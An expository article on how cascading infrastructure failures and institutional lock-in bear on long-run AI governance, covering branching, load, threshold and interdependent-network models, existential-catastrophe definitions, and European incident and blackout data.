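# Cascading failure and lock-in in long-run AI governance

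## Two ways a small event can have large and lasting effects

In a cascading failure, the failure of one part or system causes failures in others that depend on it. Lock-in occurs when an early choice of technology, institution or rule becomes very likely to persist because the alternatives have become very hard to reach. Engineers use the idea of a cascade mostly to understand power grids and computer networks. Economists and historians use lock-in to explain why some technologies and institutions outlive the reasons for choosing them. AI risk researchers have borrowed both ideas because each describes how something small, like a bad software update or a hurried contract, could lead to harm far out of proportion to it.

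An invented case shows the difference. Suppose one company sells an AI service that a country's hospitals use to schedule beds, its banks use to screen card payments for fraud, and its freight firms use to assign loads to lorries. At 6 a.m. the company sends out a faulty update. Hospitals lose the bed schedule and start turning ambulances away. The fraud screen can no longer score card payments, so it rejects them all. Freight firms cannot assign loads, and drivers who already have one cannot pay for fuel. By noon, some hospitals with only a day's stock of certain supplies are ringing suppliers whose lorries are not moving. At 3 p.m. the company withdraws the update. Most services are back by evening, but the freight backlog takes a week to clear.

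Now take the same country and the same service, but with no faulty update or any other failure. The health ministry buys the service on a two-year contract, as a stopgap while it designs its own. Hospitals convert their patient records into the format that the service reads. Nursing schools teach students to use the service. Parliament passes a law on hospital waiting times that refers to the service's schedule. Two rival suppliers close because they have no large customers left. Each step is sensible at the time, and each makes the service harder to leave. Thirty years later, the ministry has renewed the temporary contract fourteen times, and the officials who remember the plan for a replacement have retired.

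A small event can have a large effect that doesn't last, or a lasting effect that isn't large. The outage reached millions of people but was over in a week, while the contract concerned one ministry's purchasing and outlasted the careers of everyone who signed it. The contract need not have been a bad one, because lock-in means that a choice is hard to undo, whether or not anyone has a reason to undo it.

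A similar outage happened in July 2024, when the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update for Windows computers. Screens went dead at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services around the world (Michigan Public, 2024). The update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024), but the disruption was wide because of who owned them. The computers failed together because they had all received the same flawed file. This was a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail because they share a flaw, without one causing the next to fail. The failure then cascaded to the airlines and hospitals because they needed the computers to operate.

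AI services had a milder episode on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all suffered outages within a few hours of each other and recovered the same way, within hours. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error that it fixed in a little over half an hour, though a second spell of errors followed. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". That apology suggests that other firms depended on the site, but nobody had publicly confirmed a common cause for the three outages. Failures can coincide because of a cascade, a shared flaw or bad luck, and timing alone is not enough to establish which.

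### Systems and what they need from each other

A system here is a set of parts that together deliver something, such as a hospital, a payment network, or a ministry and its suppliers. One system depends on another when a change in the second can affect how well the first works. This dependence can be indirect. The hospitals in the invented case bought nothing from the card network, but they ran short of supplies partly because drivers could not pay for fuel.

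Dependence also varies in degree and changes with circumstances. A hospital doesn't need a diesel delivery on an ordinary day. Once a storm has cut the power and the backup generator has run for long enough, the hospital needs diesel, a lorry, a driver and a road clear of fallen trees. A list of the hospital's dependencies drawn up under normal conditions would leave these out.

Interdependence means that two systems each need the other in order to work. CIPedia's *Interdependency*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, gives the example of energy and water: waterworks need electricity to run, and the energy sector needs water for its daily operations. The two needs do not have to be equally strong. The entry also carries a deflating remark, which is that mutual dependence "seldom occurs". It cites two analyses of incident records, one by van Eeten and colleagues from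 2011 and one by Luiijf and Klaver from 2021, in which mutual dependence hardly appeared, and was weak where it did. Much of what people call interdependence is therefore probably one-way dependence. (Incident records are better evidence about common disruptions than about rare, very large ones, so the finding does not rule out loops in the worst cases.)

How a failure develops depends partly on whether systems depend on each other in a chain or a loop. In a chain of one-way dependences, a failure spreads until it reaches systems that nothing else needs. In a loop, it can return to where it began and make the original failure worse. In the invented case, the hospitals depend on the AI company, but the company does not need the hospitals to run its servers. It does need electricity. If the grid operator used the same AI service to balance supply and demand, the company and the grid would be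 interdependent, and a fault in either could spread to the other and back.

### AGI

Many of the arguments about very long-lasting effects concern AI much more capable than a scheduling service, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its short guide *AGI* that definitions vary, and gives the common one as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds humans across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) uses a stricter definition, an AI system that no individual human could beat at any task on either quality or cost.

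The argument for lock-in depends on the clause about cost. An AI that matched every expert at a hundred times the wage would satisfy the common definition, but organisations would still employ people, whose aims often differ from their employer's. AGI as Finnveden and colleagues define it would let an institution automate every task its survival requires, at a price it could afford. Their claims are mostly about what would be feasible, and they say much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

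### What long-run AI governance covers

The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* defines its field as the study and shaping of the "norms, policies, laws, processes, and institutions" that affect how people research, develop, deploy and use AI. The proposals it covers range from safety practices inside a single laboratory to licensing regimes and multilateral agreements. In long-run AI governance, the same instruments (laws, treaties, company commitments, institutions) are judged by their effects over decades or longer.

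Judging a policy over a longer period can change whether it looks good. Over two years, the ministry's contract is good if the service is cheap and the beds are well scheduled. Over thirty years, it matters more whether the ministry kept a copy of the patient records in a format that another supplier could read.

*Foundations for the Future* (2021), a paper on building institutions to govern AI, argues that institutions are difficult to change once they exist, so those that governments create now will constrain or help what later governments attempt. A decision not to create an institution can have the same effect. The paper also acknowledges that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to forecast which governance frameworks AI will need. People are therefore making decisions that are hard to undo at the time when they know least about what those decisions need to achieve.

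One policy can also close off another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, considers a short pause in AI development to prepare for a long-term moratorium. One open question is how to avoid a situation that would make the moratorium harder to achieve. Critical knowledge or AI chips might already have spread too widely, bad policies and norms might stand in the way, or the public might strongly disapprove. Another open question is which decisions people have to make before the pause and which can wait. Both questions are useful for assessing any AI policy, even for someone who thinks a moratorium is a bad idea.

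Durability is not a fault in itself. Finnveden and colleagues point out that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. Someone who judges a rule by its effects over a century has to ask both what it fixes in place and what it leaves later people free to change.

### What makes a disaster an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent bad regime. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) counts a risk as existential if it could end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's prospects for developing well. Such destruction must be both permanent and drastic. The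 invented outage was drastic for the patients in the diverted ambulances, but the country recovered. The contract may be close to permanent, but a clumsy way of scheduling beds barely affects humanity's prospects.

Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why permanence matters. Compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because if everyone dies there is no later history. Bostrom estimates the loss at 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each, if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. The estimate depends on assumptions that many philosophers dispute,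 in particular that a life counts equally whether or not the person already exists. It is easier to accept that a permanent loss is much worse than a setback.

Bostrom notes that one might expect even a complete collapse of global civilisation, say after a nuclear war, to end in rebuilding. By the same reasoning, anyone who predicts permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would not occur. This requirement applies to cascades generally, because showing that a failure would spread across the whole world establishes that it would be a disaster, but not that recovery would be impossible.

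A harm can also fall short of being existential even if people never recover from it. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) calls a risk "endurable" if people can either recover from the damage or find ways of coping with it. The ministry's harm is endurable in the second sense, because the ministry copes even though it never gets out of its contract.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that an outcome can count as irreversible without being literally impossible to reverse, since almost nothing meets that standard. Even after extinction, there is a tiny chance that a quantum fluctuation would put humanity back, atom for atom. She describes a more realistic case, a global dictatorship that will very likely last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. It would be strange if that 1% chance kept the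 dictatorship from counting as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves's preferred approach replaces possibility with expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V_C > α (V − V_X),

where V is the expected value of humanity's future beforehand, V_C is its expected value supposing that C happens, V_X is its expected value supposing immediate and painless extinction, and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do for α, and that 50% would also be reasonable.

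Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100 and V_X is 0, that life under a lasting dictatorship is worth roughly nothing, and that an overthrow restores everything. With a 1% chance of overthrow, V_C is 1 and the loss is 99, which exceeds the threshold whether α is 50% or 90%. With a 30% chance, the loss is 70, so the dictatorship is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% and a lesser catastrophe if α is 90%. On this view reversibility comes in degrees, and where exactly to draw the line is a little arbitrary. Greaves accepts that because the concept itself is vague in the same way.

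Greaves's formula does not require permanence, and she gives a case in which this matters. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. With enough victims, the expected loss could equal that from extinction, even though the world recovers. Greaves calls the case unrealistic and says one might add a permanence condition to keep the focus on the dangers people actually worry about, all of which would make the whole future worse. Bostrom's wording already includes that condition.

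People living through such an event might not be able to tell. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes over the world with the help of powerful AI and is permanently secure, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else rationally continues to hope for a successful revolt. Greaves is inclined to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that people who later discovered the truth would only be learning about it. Similarly, on a much smaller scale, leaving stopped being a realistic option for the health ministry at some point in those thirty years, and probably nobody noticed when it happened.

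Ord (2020) writes in *The precipice* that to lose our potential "means getting locked into a bad set of futures", whether those are futures without humans, without civilisation, or with a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. If Ord is right, every existential catastrophe involves lock-in, though most lock-in falls far short of existential catastrophe. A cascade belongs in the same category only if it ends in a state from which people are very unlikely to return.

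How far these ideas apply to AI depends on when a failure spreads, when a choice becomes permanent or nearly so, and which of the risks attributed to AI would meet either condition. In cascade models, whether a failure spreads depends largely on how many further failures each failure causes. Theories of path dependence explain lasting choices by the growing difficulty of switching to an alternative. The most disputed question is which AI risks would meet either condition, and whether any would do so on a scale from which the world could not recover.

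## How models explain cascading failure

In a cascading failure, unlike a common-cause failure, the later failure would not have happened without the earlier one. For example, a telephone exchange may stop working because the substation that powers it fails. If a flood puts both under water, the exchange would have failed even if the substation had not, so the two failures have a common cause.

One large shock can also do great damage without any cascade. An earthquake that brings down four hundred buildings has usually damaged each of them directly, so the number of collapsed buildings doesn't show whether failures spread. But a common cause or a large shock often produces the first failures of a cascade. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) separates the two stages. It treats outages that tend to occur together as the trigger, then estimates the risk that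 a cascade follows.

The distinction is harder to draw in historical records, which often give the time of a failure but not its cause. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (2018) groups a utility's power line outages by timing. An outage more than an hour after the previous one starts a new cascade, and outages less than a minute apart within a cascade belong to the same generation. Most of the resulting "cascades" have only one generation. The method is practical, but it would treat a storm that brings down two unrelated lines twenty minutes apart as a cascade of two generations, so a ratio estimated this way may count some common-cause failures as propagation.

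### Branching: counting the next failures

The simplest model ignores what the parts are and counts only how many further failures each failure directly causes. The average is the propagation ratio, r. One initial failure causes r further failures on average, each of those causes r more, which makes r² in the next generation, and so on. The expected total S, including the initial failure, is

S = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), for r below 1.

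Multiplying the sum by r removes only its first term, so rS = S − 1, which gives S = 1/(1 − r). Counting the first failure, the average total is 2 failures when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9, and 100 when r is 0.99. A small increase in r therefore adds far more failures when r is close to 1 than when it is low. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 0.2 failures to the average total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 10.

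Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. Suppose the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean r, the usual choice for counts of many individually unlikely events. When r is 0.9, about 41% of initial failures cause no others, and a few very large cascades bring the average size up to 10. When r is exactly 1, cascade sizes follow a power law, and cascades of more than 10,000 failures are only about ten times rarer than cascades of more than 100. When r is above 1, a cascade may die out by chance or grow until it runs out of parts that can fail. At 1.5, about 42% die out.

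Recorded power line outages are far from that regime. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) puts their ratio r at 0.28. But a ratio for one network can be misleading if other networks are involved. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) replaces the single number with a table of ratios, one for each way a failure of one type can cause a failure of another. The table's largest eigenvalue then serves as r for the combined systems.

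An invented example shows how much links between networks can change the expected size of a cascade. Each failure in a power grid causes, on average, 0.4 further grid failures and 0.5 failures in a communication network. Each communication failure causes, on average, 0.4 further communication failures and 0.5 grid failures. Someone who studies either network alone finds a ratio of 0.4 and expects about 1.7 failures in total, including the first. Across both networks, each failure causes 0.9 others, so the expected total is 10. If the grid did not depend on the communication network, a grid failure would lead to a total of about 3 failures, so the feedback between the networks accounts for the other 7.

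A branching model takes r as an input, which someone has to estimate from data, and doesn't describe how one failure causes another. In the basic version, r stays the same however far the cascade has gone. The other three models each describe a mechanism that produces further failures, so they can help explain why r is high or low.

### Load redistribution

Suppose three power lines each carry 60 units of electricity to a town, and each can carry at most 80. If one line fails, the town still draws 180 units, so the other two have to carry 90 each, and both fail. The lines depended on each other in a way that wasn't obvious, because each could stay within its limit only while the others carried their share. If operators cut the town's demand by 20 units before the two lines failed, they would save both, and the town would lose 20 units instead of 180.

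Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, extended this idea to networks of thousands of nodes (the points in a network, such as substations or routers). In their model every node sends one unit to every other node along the shortest path. A node's load L is the number of shortest paths that run through it, and its capacity C is somewhat larger than its normal load:

C = (1 + α)L,

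where α is the spare margin. When a node fails, the traffic that ran through it takes new paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails as well, the traffic moves again, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

The results depended heavily on which node failed. Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had very many links and most had few. Removing a random node had almost no effect. With a margin of 20%, removing the node with the highest load started a cascade that disconnected more than 3,000 others. Doubling every node's normal capacity still left a loss of more than 20%. In a network where every node had exactly three links, neither kind of removal started a cascade, even with a margin of 5%. Motter and Lai also ran the model on a map of the western United States power grid, where the loss of one high-load node more than halved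 the largest connected part. Electricity does not follow shortest paths, so this figure is better read as a warning about uneven loads than as a forecast for that grid.

Overloads can occur far from the original failure. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the same model to links instead of nodes and gives an example in which one broken link overloads distant ones. An operator who checks only the area around a fault could miss the next failure.

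The order of events also affects how large a cascade becomes. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, compares power grid models that can have the same networks and loads but differ in one rule. If only one overloaded line fails at a time, and the current settles before the next one fails, blackout sizes roughly follow a power law. If all overloaded lines fail at once, blackouts tend to be either small or very large.

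*Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) generalises a load model in which a disturbance raises the load on every line and those with too little spare capacity fail. A branching process approximates the sizes of the resulting blackouts. So r can be a fair summary of a load cascade, although it will be higher on an evening of heavy demand than in the middle of the night.

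### Thresholds

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) wanted to explain why systems that withstand many small shocks occasionally suffer a huge cascade from a shock that looks no different. His model was mainly about people who copy one another's choices, but he meant it to help explain infrastructure failures too. Each node has a threshold and fails once that fraction of its neighbours has failed. With a threshold of 18%, one failed neighbour is enough to make a node with five neighbours fail (20%), but not a node with six (about 17%).

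Watts called a node vulnerable if a single failed neighbour is enough to bring it down. A small initial failure can spread through a very large network only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that takes up a sizeable share of it. In the notation of Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, with r in place of their symbol, the ratio that has to exceed 1 is

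r = (1/z) Σ k(k − 1) p_k F(1/k).

Here p_k is the share of nodes with k links, z is the average number of links, F(1/k) is the share of nodes with a threshold of 1/k or less, and the sum runs over k from 2 upwards. A random link from a failed node leads to a node with k links with probability k·p_k/z, because nodes with more links are easier to reach. That node is vulnerable with probability F(1/k), and if it fails, it can pass the failure on through its other k − 1 links. The sum is therefore the propagation ratio in the early stages of a cascade.

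Adding links to the network raises this ratio because each failing node reaches more neighbours, but also lowers it because each neighbour loses a smaller fraction of its support. With links placed at random and every threshold at 18%, the formula gives a ratio of 0.5 when nodes average half a link, 1.9 when they average three links, and 0.34 when they average eight. Global cascades occur only when nodes average between about one and six links.

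Near the lower edge of that window, cascades come in all sizes. Near the upper edge, almost every shock dies out immediately, but the rare one that spreads reaches nearly the whole network because there are so many links to carry it. In one set of 1,000 trials close to the upper edge, Watts saw a single global cascade. Anyone who had seen only the other 999 would have thought the network very stable. A long record of harmless small failures is therefore weak evidence that a densely connected system is safe, at least if its parts behave like Watts's nodes.

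Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal let thresholds vary from node to node and found that whether more links eventually suppress cascades depends on how many nodes have thresholds close to zero. If the share of nodes with a threshold below x shrinks in proportion to x^a, then r scales as z^(1−a) in a dense random network. When a is above 1, fragile nodes are scarce and adding links eventually suppresses cascades. When a is below 1, there are so many fragile nodes that every added link makes spreading easier. The two researchers also stress that a ratio r above 1 shows that a small failure can spread widely, but not how likely a particular failure is to do so or how far it will go.

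Widespread failure can also happen when the ratio is below 1, if the initial shock is big enough. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) simulates the same kind of network and describes settings in which a single failed node never starts a global cascade but a large enough batch almost always does. In one case, the change came when about 215 nodes failed at the start. Failure then spread because nodes that could withstand one failed neighbour had two or three. A common-cause failure is most dangerous in these settings because it can make the whole batch fail at once.

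### Two networks that need each other

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied what happens when failures can pass back and forth between two networks, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it.

Begin with one network whose nodes have k links each on average, placed at random. Some initial damage destroys part of it and leaves a fraction p of the nodes. The model counts a node as working only if it belongs to the giant cluster, the one connected group that contains a sizeable share of the whole network. Smaller fragments count as dead. Let P be the fraction of the original nodes that end up in the giant cluster. To be in it, a node must have survived the damage, which has probability p, and at least one of its links must lead into the cluster. On average kP of its links do, and since the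 links are random, the chance that none does is e^(−kP). Hence

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

When P is small, the bracket is close to kP and the right-hand side is close to pkP. A positive solution exists only if pk is greater than 1. As the damage increases and p falls towards 1/k, the giant cluster shrinks smoothly to zero.

Now add a second random network with the same k, and pair each node with a partner in the other network, so that neither can work without the other. A node needs a link into the surviving cluster in its own network, and its partner needs one in the other network. The two sets of links are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

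P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

The square changes the character of the solution. When P is very small, the right-hand side is close to pk²P², which is smaller than P, so a very small surviving cluster cannot sustain itself. Either a substantial cluster survives or none does. To find the limit, write x for kP and rearrange the equation as

pk = x/(1 − e^(−x))².

The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554, at x = 1.2564. (Setting the derivative to zero gives e^x = 1 + 2x.) If pk is below this minimum, no cluster can survive. The pair therefore collapses at p = 2.4554/k, and just before the collapse a fraction 1.2564/k of the nodes is still working.

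With four links per node, a single network falls apart only after losing 75% of its nodes, while the interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39%. Just before the collapse, 31% of the original nodes are still working, and slightly more damage reduces that share to zero. A single network missing the same 39% would still have 54% of its original nodes connected and working.

The equation gives the end state, and Buldyrev and colleagues also worked out the stages before it. With four links per node, initial damage of 40% is just past the limit. Of the 60% of nodes that remain in the first network, some are in small fragments that stop working, which leaves 53%. The failed nodes' partners in the second network stop too, which breaks that network into pieces and leaves 43%. The damage passes back to the first network, and the working fraction falls to 39%, 36% and 34%. For several stages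 it then falls by only one or two percentage points at a time, and the cascade seems to be ending. By the eleventh stage the fraction is 25%. The decline then speeds up, and at the fifteenth stage nothing is left.

That slow middle period connects this model with the branching one. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) describes it as a stage in which the propagation ratio is about 1, so each round of failures causes another of roughly the same size. Valdez and colleagues suggest that a small amount of repair at this stage could stop the cascade. Operators would have to recognise this stage, but a system losing one or two percent per round looks a lot like one that is stabilising.

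Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a pair of interdependent networks is more vulnerable to random damage when some nodes have many more links than others, which is the opposite of what happens in a single network. A single network with a few highly connected hubs withstands random damage well because the damage usually misses the hubs. In an interdependent pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does.

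### Objections to the interdependent model

Power engineers object that the model leaves out the flow of electricity. A real substation stops working because it has no supply or because a line is overloaded, not because it has lost contact with the largest connected part of the grid. Operators sometimes split a grid into separate islands to stop a cascade from spreading, and a model that treats small fragments as failed would count this remedy as damage.

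Valdez and colleagues, who include Buldyrev and his co-author Shlomo Havlin, concede that the model "cannot be directly applied" to a power grid and its control system, which the original paper mentioned only as an illustration. They argue that simple models show what kinds of behaviour a mechanism can produce, while a realistic model has so many parameters that it is hard to see which of them caused the result. This seems fair, but it means the 39% figure shows only that mutual dependence can turn a gradual decline into a sudden collapse, and can't be used to estimate how much damage any actual country could absorb.

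Some physical evidence for the mechanism comes from an experiment that Gross and colleagues describe, with two stacked superconducting networks separated by a layer that conducts heat but not electricity. When part of one network loses its superconductivity, it gives off heat, which makes parts of the other more likely to lose theirs. Each network changed state gradually on its own as the temperature rose, but when coupled, both changed abruptly and together. The experiment supports the claim that feedback between two networks can produce an abrupt transition in a real material, but it provides no evidence about how infrastructure is wired. Gross and colleagues accept that nobody can run the controlled test on infrastructure.

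Another objection is that complete mutual dependence is unrealistic, since many communication sites have batteries or generators. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews what happens when only some nodes depend on a partner. In its examples, random networks still collapsed abruptly when 80% of nodes were dependent, but they broke down gradually, as a single network does, when only 10% were. Some independent capacity can therefore prevent sudden collapse, even if it can't prevent all the damage.

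How abruptly a network collapses depends on the distance between nodes that depend on each other. Valdez and colleagues discuss models on a square grid, where each node links only to its immediate neighbours but may also depend on another node. If that other node can be at any distance, even a small proportion of dependent nodes is enough to cause an abrupt collapse. If it must be within about eight grid steps, the collapse is gradual even when every node is dependent. At intermediate distances, some networks withstand scattered failures, but a single hole above a critical size spreads until the whole network fails. This critical size does not depend on the size of the network. Local dependence, such as a telephone exchange that takes power from the nearest substation, therefore looks less dangerous than dependence on something far away.

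The most direct check on the model used data from Italy, the country that had inspired it. Researchers had mapped the Italian power grid and its communication network after the 2003 blackout, and Parandehgheibi and Modiano (2013), in *Robustness of Interdependent Networks*, used that map instead of random links. They found that at least 13 nodes would have to be removed at the same time to bring down every node in both networks. The loops of dependence in Italy were short and mostly separate, so a failure in one loop did not reach the next. But removing just three routers in the north-west would black out a third of the grid. Neither number is exact, because their version of the model ignores power flows and includes only the nodes with direct connections to generators or control centres. Still, the result weakens any argument that infers total collapse from interdependence alone.

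The same paper also reports that the arrangement of dependencies affects how far a failure spreads. If each substation powers the router that controls it, a failure stays local. If substation A powers router A, which controls substation B, which powers router B, and so on around a long ring, the loss of one node can bring down the rest in turn. In simulations, networks made of mutual pairs needed more removals to fail completely than networks with the same layout but one-way links. Interdependence between two networks can therefore be fairly harmless when it consists of many small loops, but much worse when it consists of a few long ones.

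### When more connection lowers the risk

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found that cutting connections between networks can make large cascades more likely, even though connections can also spread failure. In their model, grains of sand, standing for load, fall at random on the nodes of two networks. A node that holds more grains than it has capacity for topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may then topple too. A few links between the networks helped both, because each could absorb some of the other's excess load. When the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of one network fell by 70%.

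Beyond that point the chance rose again. Each new link opened another path for load to spill over from the neighbouring network. It also added capacity, so the whole system held more load that could feed a cascade. Two grids that each connect to reduce their own worst cascades may therefore make the combined system's worst cascade larger. The amount of connection that best prevents a network's large cascades also makes small ones more common.

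*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) addresses the objection that Buldyrev's model leaves out the physics of electricity. It first compares Watts's threshold rule with a simulation of power flows on a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid. The grid was much more vulnerable with realistic flows, so leaving out the physics had made it look safer than it was. The criticism of Buldyrev's model might lead one to expect the opposite.

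Korkali and colleagues then connected the grid to a communication network, knocked out 5% of the nodes at random, and varied the share of grid nodes with a communication link. In Buldyrev's model, every additional link made the grid less robust. They compared this with three versions in which the communication network reported overloads to a control centre and carried back instructions to reduce supply or demand. In the first version, communication nodes kept working through power cuts. In the second, they might fail when their local power did. In both, more links made the grid more robust, and it was most robust when every grid node had a link. In the third version, the failure of a communication node immediately shut down the generators and customers at that location, and more links made the grid less robust. Korkali and colleagues regard that version as unrealistic because engineers design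 systems to avoid such shutdowns.

The three studies are compatible because each models a different kind of connection. In Brummitt and colleagues' model, connections carry load, and adding them helps up to a point. In Korkali and colleagues' model, they mainly carry control signals. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, they only make each system depend on the other, so adding more can only do damage. Whether it is safe to connect two systems therefore depends on what passes between them and on how each responds when the other fails.

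### Four conditions for a cascade

The models differ in their details, but between them they imply four conditions under which a small failure can become a very large one.

A failure can cascade only if one part really depends on another, meaning that it stops working, or works much worse, when the other fails. A link on a diagram isn't enough. Valdez and colleagues point out that if faults in a control system never cause faults in the grid it controls, adding the control system can only make the grid more robust. A dependence can also exist where no diagram shows a link, as it did among the three power lines to the town.

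For failure to spread widely without a large initial shock, the propagation ratio usually has to be near or above 1, counted across all the systems involved and under the conditions at the time. If the town with three lines draws only 120 units at night, losing one line leaves 60 on each of the others, well within their limit of 80. During the day, losing one line brings down the other two. A ratio measured on ordinary days may therefore be too low for a day when the systems are under more strain.

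The failure has to spread through tight coupling, in which effects pass between parts too fast, or with too little slack, for people or automatic controls to intervene. Slower cascades leave time for remedies, some of which seem counterproductive. In load models, switching off some lightly loaded nodes straight after the first failure reduces the final damage, because those nodes send out more traffic than they carry for others. Valdez and colleagues report a best proportion of nodes to switch off and, in another model, a best time to begin repairs. Both remedies require someone to act while the cascade is still under way.

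Finally, there must be no intact reserve, meaning no backup, spare capacity or independent part that the failure cannot reach. A reserve can protect a system without covering all of it, and making the most highly connected nodes independent protects interdependent networks better than doing the same for an equal number of random nodes. But a reserve that shares a flaw with the system it protects may fail at the same time, like a backup server that has received the same faulty update. A reserve also affects recovery, because some kinds of repair need a working part to start from. In one repair model that Valdez and colleagues describe, crews restore failed pairs of nodes at the edge of the part that still works, and the whole system recovers if they succeed often enough.

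## What blackouts, outages and disasters show about cascades

The models show how one failure could bring down a whole system, but the best evidence on how often failures spread comes from a database of serious infrastructure disruptions that a Dutch research group updated daily from news reports around the world. In *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*, Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2010) looked for patterns in Europe using the data up to June 2009, when the database held more than 4,500 events. They found that fewer sectors start cascades than many models assume, and that the reports hardly ever described interdependence.

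An earlier analysis, *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009), covered 1,749 failures in 29 European countries. It traced 60% of cascades to the energy sector, 28% to telecommunications and the internet, 5% to transport and 3% to water. Energy failures that triggered others caused about two disruptions in other sectors on average.

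*The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) found much the same pattern in 830 incident reports from the Netherlands, with 47% of cascades starting in energy and 44% in telecommunications. Cascades were not rare, but they followed a few one-way paths, such as from a power cut to a dead telephone network, and most stopped quickly.

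The average of two further disruptions is not comparable to the propagation ratio, which has to stay below 1 if cascades are to die out. The average leaves out all the energy failures that triggered nothing, and it covers only the first step. If a power cut disables a telephone network and a railway, and neither failure causes another, the cascade ends at three failures. One-way dependence can spread a failure to many systems, but it takes a loop, or a high ratio within one sector, to keep the cascade going.

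There are good reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Journalists report what the public notices, so they miss many small failures that spread no further. They also rarely follow a failure through its later stages. A report on a blackout will probably mention the stranded trains but not that a substation's control room lost its data link an hour later. That kind of feedback would count as interdependence. The European data also end in June 2009, before hospitals, banks and shops came to depend on the same few cloud providers.

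Van Eeten and colleagues' findings weaken the claim that cascades are typically long and unpredictable. The researchers also concluded that the findings weaken the case for more intrusive public oversight of infrastructure, but the data don't support that conclusion. The case for oversight could rest on a few very bad events, and counting typical events is a poor way to study those.

### Newer records

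Reports that companies must file by law avoid some of the problems with news stories. European telecoms operators have to report significant incidents to national regulators. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), produced for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, collects 188 of these incidents. The failure began with a third party in 65 of them, and none of the 188 crossed a border.

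The number of incidents gives little idea of how much harm they did. Faulty software changes and updates played a part in only 14% of the incidents, but those incidents accounted for 515 million of the 1,743 million user-hours lost. (A user-hour is one user without service for one hour.) Cable cuts were more frequent but accounted for 331 million. The number of reported incidents rose by about a fifth from the year before, while the user-hours lost fell by more than half.

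*Extreme flood and storm impacts propagation* (Diakakis, Besiou and colleagues, 2026) combines field surveys, operators' reports and official bulletins from several extreme floods and storms in Europe. Damage to roads and power distribution repeatedly led to failures in drinking water, sewage treatment, hospitals, telecommunications and emergency response. Water failures then led to contamination and disease. Service outages could spread across a region or a whole country even when the flooded area was small.

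In the extreme events that Diakakis and colleagues chose, energy is again a main starting point, but water and transport matter much more than in the news database, and digital services appear mostly among the systems that other failures disrupt. We would expect this if the starting point depends on the hazard, since a flood washes out roads and pumping stations directly. Because the study covers only extreme events, it is useful for tracing the paths that severe cascades take but not for estimating how common cascades are.

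### The heavy tail of blackout sizes

Power grids have the best records of rare, very large failures. American utilities must report any blackout above certain thresholds, such as one that cuts off more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour. Carreras, Newman and colleagues analysed 427 such blackouts in North America between 1984 and 1998, or about one every 13 days, in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004).

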